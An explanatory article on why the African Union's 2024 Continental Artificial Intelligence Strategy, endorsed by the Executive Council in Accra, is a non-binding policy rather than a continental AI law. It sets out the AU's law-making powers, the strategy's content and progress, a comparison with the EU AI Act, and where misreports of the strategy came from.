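# The mistaken claim that the African Union adopted a binding continental AI law

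## What did the African Union adopt in July 2024, and why is it not a law?

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a policy document on how African states can develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. The Executive Council of the African Union (AU), made up of ministers from the organisation's 55 member states, endorsed the strategy in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024. A binding text creates a legal duty whose breach has legal consequences, and the endorsement created no such duty for any government, company or person. The strategy is therefore not a binding continental law, a treaty or an African counterpart of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, though some people mistake it for one of these.

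The mistake is understandable because the AU can make binding rules, the text that the ministers approved in Accra is titled "decision", and the AU's founding treaty permits sanctions against states that ignore the Union's policies.

### The AU and its organs

The AU was established by a treaty, the Constitutive Act, which dates from July 2000 and took effect in May 2001. Its supreme organ is the Assembly of heads of state and government, which meets at least once a year. The Assembly determines the Union's common policies, adopts its budget and monitors whether member states comply with its decisions. It may delegate any of its powers to another organ.

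The Executive Council answers to the Assembly. Its members are normally foreign ministers, though a government may send someone else. Under the Act, the Council coordinates and decides policy in areas of common interest, including science and technology, transport and communications, so an AI strategy falls well within its remit. Like the Assembly, the Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

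The Specialized Technical Committees, made up of ministers or senior officials for a given sector, prepare programmes and submit them to the Council. The AU Commission, which is the secretariat, drafted the strategy.

### How the AU can bind its members

A strategy sets goals and recommends steps towards them. Governments can follow it closely, loosely or not at all, and its contents become law only where a national legislature or ministry enacts them. AU officials call turning a continental text into national policy or law "domestication".

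A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it, usually through a formal step called ratification. A directly applicable regulation needs no such consent from each country. For example, a company in Portugal has to obey the EU AI Act even though the Portuguese parliament never passed it.

Treaties, such as the Constitutive Act, are the AU's most familiar way of creating legal duties. Each state ratified the Act under its own constitutional procedures, and it entered into force thirty days after two-thirds of the members of the Organisation of African Unity, the AU's predecessor, had deposited their ratifications. Amendments to the Act also require ratification, as does the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, which binds only the states that have ratified it.

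The ministers in Accra also considered treaties, but they handled the AI strategy differently and asked nobody to sign or ratify it. The African Union's *Decisions* (2024), the record of the session, contains an appeal to member states to consider signing and ratifying a 2014 protocol on the Pan-African Parliament. In the same decision that endorsed the AI strategy, the Council also voiced concern about the slow ratification of the instruments for an African Monetary Fund and an African Investment Bank.

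There is a second route, and it matters more here because it does not depend on ratification. The African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, in a version that predates a revision of 2020 and 2021, sort the decisions of both organs by their legal force:

- Regulations are binding and apply in all member states, which must align their national laws "where appropriate".
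- Directives bind states to an objective and leave them to choose the form and means of reaching it.
- Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions "are not binding" and serve to guide and harmonise the views of member states.

Regulations and directives become enforceable thirty days after publication in the AU's Official Journal, or on another date specified in the decision. They bind the member states, the AU's organs and Africa's regional economic communities, and a state that does not implement them faces sanctions. If the Council made the decision, the Assembly must approve the sanctions first.

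On paper, then, the Executive Council could have issued a binding regulation on AI. What it adopted in July 2024 is not a law because the Council did not use this power, rather than because the AU lacks it.

The older rule numbers (33 and 34 for the Assembly's classes of decision and their enforcement, 34 and 35 for the Council's) are unsafe as references to the rules in force today, because the rules have been revised and renumbered. The wording of the classes may have changed as well. The AU's archive lists a version amended in July 2020, the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* (2020). The African Union's *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of the Assembly* records that the Council adopted its revised rules in October 2020, before the Assembly adopted its own in February 2021. Rule 13 of the older Assembly text deals with open and closed sessions, while Article 13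 of the revised one deals with a yearly coordination meeting. The older text also has sanctions for unpaid contributions at Rule 35, but the Accra ministers cited Rule 36 for them.

The argument that the strategy is not law rests on the decision's content and how it was made, not on that wording. Under the older rules, a "decision" can take the form of a regulation, a directive or a recommendation, so the title of the Accra text does not settle its legal force. The Council did not label it as any of these.

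### From conceptual framework to endorsement

The strategy grew out of an earlier conceptual framework on AI, which the Executive Council endorsed at its 44th ordinary session. The African Union's *Decisions* (2024) records that the session took place in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February 2024. According to the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), the Council also told the Commission to speed up work on a "comprehensive, forward-looking and action-oriented" strategy. The Council did not ask for a draft treaty or regulation.

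The Commission then set up a working group of member states and pan-African organisations. From 19 to 24 April 2024 it ran online consultations, open to anyone, on AI's opportunities and risks, the capabilities African countries would need, and cooperation within Africa and beyond. Written comments were due on 25 April.

Seven weeks later, the text went before the Specialized Technical Committee on Communication and ICT, which met online from 11 to 13 June with more than 130 ministers and experts. On the last day, the African Union Commission wrote in a press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), that the strategy "provides guidance to African countries". The ministers approved the strategy together with the African Digital Compact, a statement of Africa's common position on digital policy, and both texts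 then went to the Executive Council.

The Council considered them in Accra on 18 and 19 July, five months after instructing the Commission. The strategy's cover is dated July 2024, but its acknowledgments mention the Accra session, so the Commission must have finished the published version after the vote or in expectation of it.

### The text of decision 1268

The endorsement is in decision EX.CL/Dec.1268(XLV), titled "Decision on the Reports of the Specialised Technical Committees". Six of its 77 paragraphs, 26 to 31, concern the AI strategy and the Digital Compact. Others deal with sport, youth, finance, trade and defence.

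In the first two paragraphs, the Council takes note of the June meeting and commends the ministers who attended it. In paragraph 28, the operative one, the Council "ENDORSES" the Compact and the strategy. In the next paragraph, it asks member states to support the implementation of both texts, to have their diplomats at the United Nations argue for the Compact, to take part in global negotiations on AI governance and promote the strategy there, and to ensure energy access for digital development. The Council then asks the Commission to organise an African conference on AI in 2025, to develop further AI strategies for sectors such as health and agriculture, and to send the two texts to the UN Secretary-General. Finally, it calls on development banks, partners and companies to find funding.

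A government would have trouble knowing when it had fully complied with this, because the Council did not tell states to pass a law, appoint a regulator or meet a deadline. It also did not ask them to report on their progress, although a few paragraphs earlier it had asked for national reports on youth volunteering.

The word "adopted" causes some confusion because the AU also uses it. In paragraph 30, the Council refers to "the adopted African Digital Compact and Continental AI Strategy", and according to the strategy's acknowledgments, the Council adopted it. Adopting a text makes it official but does not by itself make it law. At the same session, the Council also adopted the AU's theme for 2025 and a staffing plan for a new humanitarian agency, and neither is a law for member states. Even a treaty that the AU has adopted does not bind a state until that state consents to it.

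In paragraph 3, the Council stresses that the decision "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". "The Union" here means the AU as an organisation, and the surrounding text concerns its internal affairs. The Council recalls a moratorium on new AU bodies and offices in the preceding paragraph, and in the rest of paragraph 3 it tells the technical committees not to approve structures or budgets that the AU's policy organs have not considered. The Council was protecting the AU's budget and staffing plan, not describing the duties of member states such as Ghana or Kenya. Quoting the paragraph as proof that member states have no duties therefore reads too much into it.

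The Council's statement that the decision should have no legal or structural implications is still some indirect evidence that it did not adopt a law. Under the older rules of procedure, a regulation or directive binds the AU's organs as well as its member states, so it would plainly have legal implications for the Union. A continental AI law would presumably also need a supervisory body, which would be a structural implication. This inference should not carry much weight on its own, because the Council was not entirely consistent. In the same decision, it made the office of the AU's Youth Envoy permanent and only then asked for a study of the financial, legal and structural implications.

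Better evidence comes from the other things that the Council endorsed in decision 1268. They include:

- Egypt's bid to host the African Games in 2027
- a model policy on volunteering, as a "reference guide" from which states can "draw inspiration"
- the African Union E-Commerce Strategy
- a strategy for the fashion industry
- a common definition of micro, small and medium enterprises
- a training policy for peace support operations

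The Council used the same verb for all of these documents, and that verb expresses political approval. The Council called the volunteering policy a reference guide and did not say this of the AI strategy. If that omission made the AI strategy binding, it would also make the e-commerce and fashion strategies continental law, since the Council did not call them reference guides either.

Egypt's binding duties for the African Games come from the Host Country Agreement, a separate contract between the AU and the host state. The Council asked the Commission and the responsible committee to act if the terms of that agreement were not met. The endorsement only selected Egypt as the state to conclude the agreement, and the AI strategy has no comparable agreement behind it.

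### Could the AU punish a state that ignores the strategy?

The best argument for calling the strategy binding starts from Article 23(2) of the Constitutive Act, which allows sanctions when a member state does not comply with the Union's "decisions and policies". These can include the loss of transport and communications links with other member states, and other political and economic measures that the Assembly determines.

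The argument is that the strategy is a policy of the Union, approved by a decision of the Council, so a state that ignores it fails to comply with both and may face sanctions. If a duty is legal when breaching it has legal consequences, the duty to follow the strategy is a legal one. The older rules of procedure reserve sanctions for regulations and directives, but the Constitutive Act is a treaty that ranks above those rules, and it refers to "decisions and policies" without any such restriction.

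That reading is too broad. If every policy of the Union bound its members on pain of sanctions, a state could be sanctioned for lacking a fashion strategy or an AI policy. The AU would also have no non-binding texts, and the rules that describe recommendations as non-binding would apply to nothing.

The larger problem is the word "comply", because a state can comply only with something it could breach. On carrying out the strategy at home, the African Union asks states in decision 1268 only to "support" its implementation. A state can do that by publishing a national AI plan or, arguably, by sending a delegate to a conference, and there is no deadline after which it would be in default.

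The African Union's older rules suggest that the drafters saw this problem. They limit sanctions under Article 23(2) to a state that fails to comply "without good and reasonable cause", and the Assembly must approve the sanctions on the Council's recommendation. The Assembly must also set a time frame for compliance and specify when failure will trigger the sanctions. Decision 1268 includes neither, and it comes from the Council, which under these rules can only recommend such sanctions.

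The Accra session also shows how the AU enforces a definite duty. Each member state owes the AU an assessed contribution, and by July 2024 the states had paid about US$133 million of the US$200 million due for that year's regular budget. In decision 1272 of the same session, the Council imposed sanctions on states that had fallen behind. It imposed "cautionary" sanctions on 18 states, including Uganda, Mozambique and Libya, "intermediate" sanctions on Mali and Liberia, and "comprehensive" sanctions on Guinea and São Tomé and Príncipe. That makes 22 states, but the next paragraph of the decision puts the number recommended for sanctions at 26 without explaining the difference.

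The verb "requests" also appears in decision 1272, where the Council requests member states to pay their contributions. Something the AU requests can therefore still be mandatory, but the duty to pay contributions comes from other rules. Article 23(1) of the Constitutive Act provides for sanctions on a state that defaults, the AU's financial rules govern payment, and the scale of assessment fixes how much each state owes, so anyone can calculate whether a state such as Liberia has paid. The AI strategy has no separate source of duty like this.

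The Council could sanction states for unpaid contributions because the Assembly had delegated that power to it in February 2021. The Council's Accra decision describes that delegation as referring to Article 23(1) and does not mention Article 23(2). The decision gives no sign that the Council could also sanction a state for ignoring the AI strategy it endorsed.

It is slightly uncertain who would settle the point if a state disputed it. The Constitutive Act assigns questions of interpretation to a Court of Justice and, until that court exists, to the Assembly of heads of state, which decides them by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly could in principle read "decisions and policies" very broadly, but it would still have to specify what a government must do about AI, and by when, before it could find that the government had failed to comply.

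## What does the strategy say, and what has come of it?

The strategy is mainly a development plan. It aims to use AI to speed up Africa's social and economic transformation, limit the risks to African people and countries, and build the skills and infrastructure that AI requires. It supports Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term plan for the continent. The first of its fifteen objectives for 2030 concerns governance and regulation.

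The economic case for the strategy rests on rough estimates. The African Union cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to US$1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". These figures are inconsistent, because elsewhere in the strategy the AU puts Africa's combined GDP at about US$3.4 trillion, and 6% of that is roughly US$200 billion. A second estimate, US$110 billion to US$220 billion a year from generative AI, comes from assuming that Africa captures 5% of a global forecast. The drafters admit that evidence on AI's impact in Africa is lacking.

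### Focus areas and action areas

The summary of the strategy lists five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within Africa and beyond, and stimulating investment. Section 2.4 has six, because governance, which the summary includes under risks, gets a heading of its own. There are fifteen action areas either way, and they fall into four groups:

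- rules and safeguards: governance and regulation, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security
- uses of AI: in government, in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education, in private companies, and in start-ups
- capabilities: data and computing power, skills, research, and the public's ability to judge information
- money and cooperation: investment, coordination within Africa, a larger African role in global AI governance, and partnerships with other regions

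Only the first group deals mainly with matters that an AI law would cover. Much of the rest is practical advice. For agriculture, the AU recommends centres of excellence that would collect and share examples of AI in use, such as tools that diagnose crop diseases. For government services, it recommends starting with small experimental projects.

### How the AU wants states to govern AI

Section 2.4.1, on governance and regulation, comes closest to the subject matter of a law. The African Union starts by listing nine kinds of law that many states already have, including data protection, consumer protection, competition and cybersecurity laws, and calls enacting and fully implementing them "a crucial first step". It also recommends that governments review whether they can amend these laws to deal with harm from AI.

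Existing laws can apply to AI. Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that data protection agencies in Senegal and Morocco have acted against the use of facial recognition. Some African data protection laws also restrict automated processing that has legal effects on a person.

Next, governments identify what the existing laws miss, with help from the AU and the regional economic communities. The AU's examples are protections for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. After an open public consultation, each state should also write a national AI strategy that fits its existing priorities for jobs, health or education.

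In the last two steps, the AU calls for independent reviews and impact assessments of AI systems, and for continuing African-led research into new risks and into which governance tools work. The assessments could, for example, use a method for assessing ethical effects from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. A government could follow all five steps without passing an AI-specific law. According to Akana and King’ori, Benin sees its path mostly as updating existing institutions and rules.

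The AU proposes a regional AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to develop novel, large-scale AI systems with a potentially significant impact on African societies. A separate advisory board would give the AU and its members research, technical assistance and training. Public registers would list the AI systems in use in member states, the people they may affect, any incidents, and ways to complain. The AU also proposes model legislation, which states "can adapt to their settings and needs".

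Of these, the ethics board looks most like a regulator. It would be a licensing authority if research groups needed its approval before building a large-scale system, but the AU does not define "large-scale", require anyone to apply, or say what would happen if the board refused. The board would need a separate legal basis before it could stop a project.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The AU names the EU AI Act as one of the foreign approaches that African governance should consider, alongside a Canadian AI bill that never became law. The strategy and the EU AI Act differ on every point that makes a text enforceable:

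| | EU AI Act | AU strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Apply to companies and public bodies that supply, import, distribute or use certain AI systems | None; it contains recommendations to the AU Commission, states, companies and development partners |
| Prohibitions | Include social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | None |
| Enforcement | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | None; it recommends that states create oversight institutions |
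| Penalties | For prohibited practices, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Start | Legal duties apply in stages from February 2025 | No date of legal effect; a work programme for 2025 to 2030 |

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about two weeks after the Accra session. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties that include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The original text set the same date for most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027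 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the original date may no longer apply.

Some of the strategy's guiding principles sound like rules. One is that AI "will not discriminate against anyone" on grounds such as sex, race or disability, and another is that AI systems "shall advance peaceful and prosperous African societies". But these principles do not assign a duty to anyone in particular, and there is no procedure for complaining about a breach. Where African states have a legal duty not to discriminate, it comes from treaties such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the African Union cites in the strategy.

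The AU recommends helping states set up independent institutions that would oversee AI, enforce standards "as they emerge" and offer redress to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Until a state sets up such an institution and gives it legal powers, a person harmed by an AI system has nowhere to take a complaint under the strategy.

### Timetable, funding and responsibility

After preparations in 2024, the strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. The AU also planned to create the advisory board in those years. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, with the core projects, starts in 2028.

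The strategy has no overall budget and assigns no cost to any of the fifteen action areas. The AU proposes to raise money from governments, companies, development funds and philanthropists, to create a regional fund for responsible AI, and to hold two financing forums by 2030. It wants African governments and companies to be the main investors, so that the continent controls its own AI capabilities, but it describes the African private sector's current contribution as "insignificant". It does not say how much outside money would be acceptable, or who would pay if governments and companies did not.

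The AU says member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domesticating the strategy by developing and implementing national AI strategies. In context, this phrase describes a division of work, though read alone it could suggest a legal duty. Governments are to carry out the strategy, and the AU is to support them with training, coordination and fundraising. The AU says it will adapt this support to each country because access to electricity, broadband, data and skills varies widely.

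The monitoring arrangements are consistent with a non-binding strategy. States evaluate their own progress, including their budgets and targets, and the AU plans to publish results through an AI readiness index and an online dashboard. A low score might embarrass a government that falls behind, but the strategy sets no other consequence.

### Progress by December 2026

The first phase is almost over, and there is little public evidence of what the AU has done. The strategy calls on the AU Commission to write a five-year implementation plan. *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, an article from Ethiopia's state news agency (ENA), describes the AU as supporting member states through such a plan. The plan it mentions may be only the 2025–2030 timetable in the strategy itself, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published a separate one.

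AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (2025) is easy to mistake for the strategy, and its text also uses the phrase "Continental Strategy". It is a roadmap from the AU's development agency, separate from the text that the ministers endorsed in Accra. The request for an implementation plan went to the Commission, not to this agency.

There is no clear evidence that the AU has created the ethics board or the advisory board. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on technology rules, local languages and data ownership. Its work would overlap with that of the proposed advisory board, but no connection between the two has been established.

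The record on the African AI conference that the Executive Council requested for 2025 is better, but still ambiguous. In May 2025 the AU Commission, Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from more than 40 African countries. According to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025), the event built on the strategy, and its final communiqué declared AI a strategic priority for the continent. The AU did not describe the dialogue as the requested conference, but it may have served that purpose. The organisers planned another edition for February 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

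African governments also issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. Its most concrete proposal is a US$60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and announcing the fund does not mean the money has been raised. In a summit speech that the African Union published, Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, listed the AU's priorities for implementing the strategy, including legal instruments against bias and misuse of AI. Mataboge gave no dates or budgets for these priorities and did not mention the declaration.

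More African countries now have national AI strategies. When the AU published the continental strategy, it counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. *AI Regulation in Africa* (Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, allAfrica, 2026) reports that by June 2026 more than a dozen African states had adopted national AI policies of some kind since Mauritius published its strategy in 2018. Others are still working on theirs. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 30 November that officials and development partners had reviewed a draft.

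It is hard to know how much of this growth is due to the AU. By the AU's count, 67 countries worldwide wrote national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, so more African governments would probably have done so anyway. Similar content is weak evidence of the AU's influence, because Akana and King'ori found many of the same principles in national strategies that predate the continental one. A reference to the continental strategy in a newer national strategy would be better evidence, though a government can cite a text without changing its plans because of it. It is unclear how many of the newer strategies refer to the continental one.

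Writing a national AI strategy has also proved easier than carrying it out. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, scored twenty African countries on twelve points covering policy design and delivery. More than half had published or drafted a national strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with a budget, laws or a monitoring framework. *From strategy to sovereignty* (African Business, 2025) cites a similar finding by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that strategies are multiplying while implementation remains inconsistent.

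### Does non-binding guidance have any effect?

One argument for guidance is that it helps states agree before they negotiate with others. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, considers the strategy as an example of how African states can set out shared priorities and coordinate their positions before international talks reach their final stages. These talks now include the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Countries with little AI capacity have had limited influence on such debates, and a common position might give them more, even if it isn't binding at home.

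The strategy recommends training diplomats and holding workshops to form common African positions before major global events, so the AU clearly meant it to be used in international negotiations. This is a plausible way to gain influence, but convincing evidence that it works would require a negotiation in which African states used the strategy to change the outcome.

Guidance can also save governments work by giving them a shared starting point for national policy. *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), published by the Global Center on AI Governance, calls the strategy a timely framework for this purpose. The organisation's chief executive, Rachel Adams, helped develop the strategy, so the organisation is not a neutral judge of it.

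The main criticism is that the AU produces more policy than it can carry out. Turobov's *Strategic paradox* (2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 that touch on AI. Most were broader digital policies or communiqués, which Turobov takes as a sign of non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. Meanwhile, about 590 million Africans lack electricity. Turobov thinks the AU is deliberately ambitious in order to attract resources and build institutions that do not yet exist, but warns that frameworks without enforcement can "collapse into confusion".

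Figures from the African Union's dialogue in Addis Ababa support the concern about capacity. Africa has about 1% of the world's computing capacity for AI and 3% of its AI talent, and four countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt) received more than 83% of the continent's funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. A strategy for 55 states will therefore be much easier to carry out in Cairo or Nairobi than in most other capitals.

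For most governments, the missing budgets that Onunwa and Shehu report are probably a bigger obstacle to carrying out the strategy than its lack of legal force. A legal duty to run an AI regulator would not pay for its staff. A binding treaty might also have been slow to take effect. Akana and King'ori note that the Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force, reaching its fifteenth ratification only in 2023.

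## How was the strategy described, and where does the mistake come from?

No major news outlet appears to have reported, in English or French, that the African Union had passed a binding AI law, an African "AI Act" or an AI treaty. The first news reports were accurate. Looser wording came mainly from a law firm, a policy database and trade websites, which used the language of legal compliance. The closest thing to an outright error concerns the Malabo Convention, not the strategy. The false claim therefore seems rare in print, and readers may make the mistake more often than writers.

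### Accurate descriptions

The Ghana News Agency published one of the first reports on 19 July 2024, while the ministers were still meeting in Accra. In *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*, Arthur-Mensah wrote that the Council had approved the strategy and that the strategy "provides guidelines" on using AI. The report makes one small error by placing the Executive Council within the AU Commission, which is a separate organ.

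Xinhua, China's state news agency, also wrote "approved" in its report on 20 July. China's state broadcaster, CGTN, used the same word in *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024). In Kenya, Capital Business ran the Xinhua report as *AU approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost Africa's advancement*. In that report, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said the policy would guide governments in developing their own policies and regulations.

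Abou-Zeid also said that there "must be rules and regulations to punish" harmful uses of AI. This was a call for rules, not an announcement of them, but out of context it could be mistaken for a description of the strategy. Abou-Zeid added that only seven African countries had AI policies so far.

Later descriptions often use "adopted" instead of "approved", which is fine as long as the writer also explains what kind of text the strategy is. Biometric Update's *African Union adopts AI strategy to streamline continental digital transformation efforts*, from late July 2024, uses "adopts" in the headline and "endorsed" in the text, and presents the strategy as guidance for African countries. In May 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added the strategy to its database of AI policies as an "adopted" text that sets out policy actions and recommends tools. The allAfrica analysis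 of June 2026 also uses "has adopted", but distinguishes the strategy from draft AI laws in Kenya and Ethiopia.

### Loose descriptions

The most misleading of the loose descriptions is in *AI Watch*, a guide to AI rules around the world by the international law firm White & Case. In the AU entry, which has a 2024 copyright notice, the firm correctly states that no comprehensive, binding AI law covers the whole Union, but then writes as if one did. It says that developers are "obligated" to follow ethical standards, that transparency is "mandatory", and that foreign companies supplying AI to AU entities "must meet" standards in national and continental guidelines. It also describes separate obligations for high-, medium- and lower-risk systems, much like those in the EU AI Act. Near the end, the firm acknowledges that the strategy does not specify detailed enforcement powers or penalties.

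A foreign company that handles personal data in Kenya does have to obey Kenya's data protection law, but that duty comes from the national act, and a continental guideline adds nothing to it.

The guide's format probably explains much of the problem. Headings such as "Key compliance requirements" suit a statute, and a writer who has to fill them in for a strategy will tend to turn recommendations into duties. White & Case uses similarly loose wording for the G7. It writes that the G7's "AI regulations mandate" compliance with human rights law, although it explains elsewhere in the guide that the G7's AI principles impose no legal obligations on businesses.

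Database labels can mislead even more, because they come with little explanation. *Adopted Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital policies, labels the strategy a "design requirement" at the level of a "bi- or plurilateral agreement" and lists all 55 member states as implementers. Someone who saw only these labels could reasonably conclude that the members had signed a treaty on how to build AI systems.

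Digital Policy Alert's entry also gives the wrong date for the AU's adoption of the strategy, 17 June 2024, which is a month before the Executive Council acted. Its summary mentions a virtual session, so the compilers probably meant the online meeting of ministers that ended on 13 June. The African Union may have contributed to this error, because it wrote in the headline of its press release that day that the ministers "adopt" the strategy.

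The Digital Policy Alert database seems to label texts by subject rather than legal force. Its entry *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration* lists the political declaration signed in Kigali in April 2025 as a "data protection regulation".

An article on AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, contradicts itself by saying that the first phase of the strategy "requires every member state" to build a national AI strategy, but also that the strategy "is not a binding regulation". The second statement is correct, but a journalist can easily misreport the strategy's timetable as a list of requirements.

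Academic writing can also be imprecise. In the study of 99 AU documents, Turobov separates the strategy and "a handful of directives" from the other texts, which are said to signal "non-binding mandates". A reader could infer that the strategy is binding, but Turobov does not claim this, and may only have meant that the strategy is specifically about AI while most of the other documents are not.

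The word "adoption" causes a different kind of confusion in RegTech Africa's *African Union Approves Continental AI Strategy to Boost Adoption Across Member States*. The article is about wider use of AI, but the headline could also mean that member states are adopting the strategy one by one, as they would ratify a treaty.

### The nearest thing to a false claim

Harvard International Review's *The Transformative Impact of AI on African Union Policies* is undated but cites figures from November 2024. After introducing the EU AI Act, it states that "similar statutes have been passed" on other continents, such as Africa. Its example is the Malabo Convention, which it says the AU "ratified" on 8 June 2023.

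Almost every part of this is wrong. The Convention is not an AI statute. States ratify it, not the AU, and 8 June 2023 is the date it took effect. The magazine also writes that the Convention "requires all fifty-five AU member states to comply for continental credibility", though it notes that fifteen ratifications were enough to bring the Convention into force. Those ratifications did not bind the other forty states.

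Even the magazine article describes the strategy itself as only a "guidepost" for African countries. The magazine expected heads of state to endorse it fully by February 2025, apparently unaware that the Executive Council had already endorsed it. So a reader could finish the article believing that Africa has a binding AI law, but would be thinking of the wrong document.

### Likely causes of the mistake

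There is no direct evidence of how people come to believe that the AU has an AI law, so the causes suggested here are inferences from the wording and timing of the texts.

The mistake probably comes mainly from the AU's own vocabulary. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) uses the word "adopted", and the French version, *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), uses "adoptée". The African Union uses the same verb for treaties. In one statement, it recalls that it adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, then lists the AI strategy among the "key instruments and frameworks" of 2024. It does not explain there that the convention can bind states but the strategy cannot.

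"Domestication" is harder to interpret because it has an established legal meaning. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) explains that domesticating a regional text ordinarily involves passing legislation and setting up institutions to give effect to it. In the foreword to the strategy, Abou-Zeid urges member states to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy", which would be a call for new laws if the word had its legal meaning. But elsewhere in the strategy, the AU describes domestication as writing and carrying out national AI strategies.

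Yilma and Wodajo find the strategy inconsistent on this point because the AU also recommends that states enact or amend laws on matters such as data protection. A careful reader could therefore conclude that the AU expects states to legislate, though that expectation does not legally oblige them to do so.

The EU's AI Act and the African Union's strategy were published four weeks apart, which may have made people more likely to compare them. According to Societe Generale's *EU publication of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA or AI Act)* (2024), the EU published its act on 12 July 2024, six days before the Accra session opened, and it began to take effect on 1 August. The African Union published the strategy online on 9 August and called the strategy's endorsement a "landmark decision". PovoNews' *African Union launches Continental AI strategy* mentions the two texts in consecutive sentences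 and takes the AU's strategy as a sign of "a more proactive approach to AI regulation".

Some readers probably also assume that the AU makes laws the way the EU does. Both organisations have "Union" in their names and a body called the Commission, and the EU is better known.

The history of the EU AI Act could encourage the same assumption. Yilma and Wodajo recount that the European Commission set out an AI strategy in April 2018 and a coordinated plan that December, in which it hinted at the need for legislation. Someone who knows that the act followed these documents might take the AU's strategy for the first stage of an African act, but Yilma and Wodajo find no clear path in it to a continental treaty or even a more detailed non-binding instrument.

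The separate roadmap from the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, adds to the confusion. It has "Regulation" in its title and covers the same years as the strategy. The African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of experts that advises the AU and its members, guided the work, and the agency dated the result February 2025. Its proposals include:

- harmonised regulatory frameworks and certification standards for AI
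- a continental dashboard to track progress and ensure "compliance with ethical AI frameworks"
- an AI Governance Advisory Council
- an AU fund for investment in AI

AUDA-NEPAD describes the roadmap as a "complementary resource" to the strategy and a "practical guide" for member states, and the panel's role is to provide analysis and recommendations, although certification and compliance sound like a regulator's work. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that on governance the roadmap "merely provides high-level recommendations". The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its title suggests regulation while the AU role it describes is to set the agenda.

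Newer texts could produce similar mistakes. *The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, says that the Kigali declaration "is not merely a statement of intent" and that it "mandates" new education programmes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, the AU's Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI governance, peace and security on 16 April 2026. The communiqué's legal force depends on its wording and the Council's powers, and it does not change the status of the 2024 strategy, which came from a different AU organ.

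### Published corrections

Several researchers have stated the strategy's status plainly, though not in reply to any particular false report. Yilma and Wodajo give the most detailed account, writing that "strategy is not legislation", though legislation may later help carry a strategy out.

They also argue that the AU's overall aim was to influence negotiations at the United Nations. Their main evidence is a speech to the Executive Council by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission. Mahamat said the strategy and the African Digital Compact would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024.

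Yilma and Wodajo go too far when they infer from this that the strategy can hardly count as a governance instrument. The UN talks ended before the strategy's first phase began, and a text meant only for those talks would not need a work programme up to 2030. Their point about legislation does not depend on this inference, though.

Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, writes that the strategy differs from the EU AI Act "in its non-binding nature", and that implementation is therefore likely to vary with each country's political will.

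*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa* (2026), published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, distinguishes hard law from soft law using a theory by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. The theory compares international rules on three scales: how binding they are, how precise they are, and how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Hard law scores high on all three. African AI strategies, including the AU's, score low on all three, which places them at the softest end of soft law.

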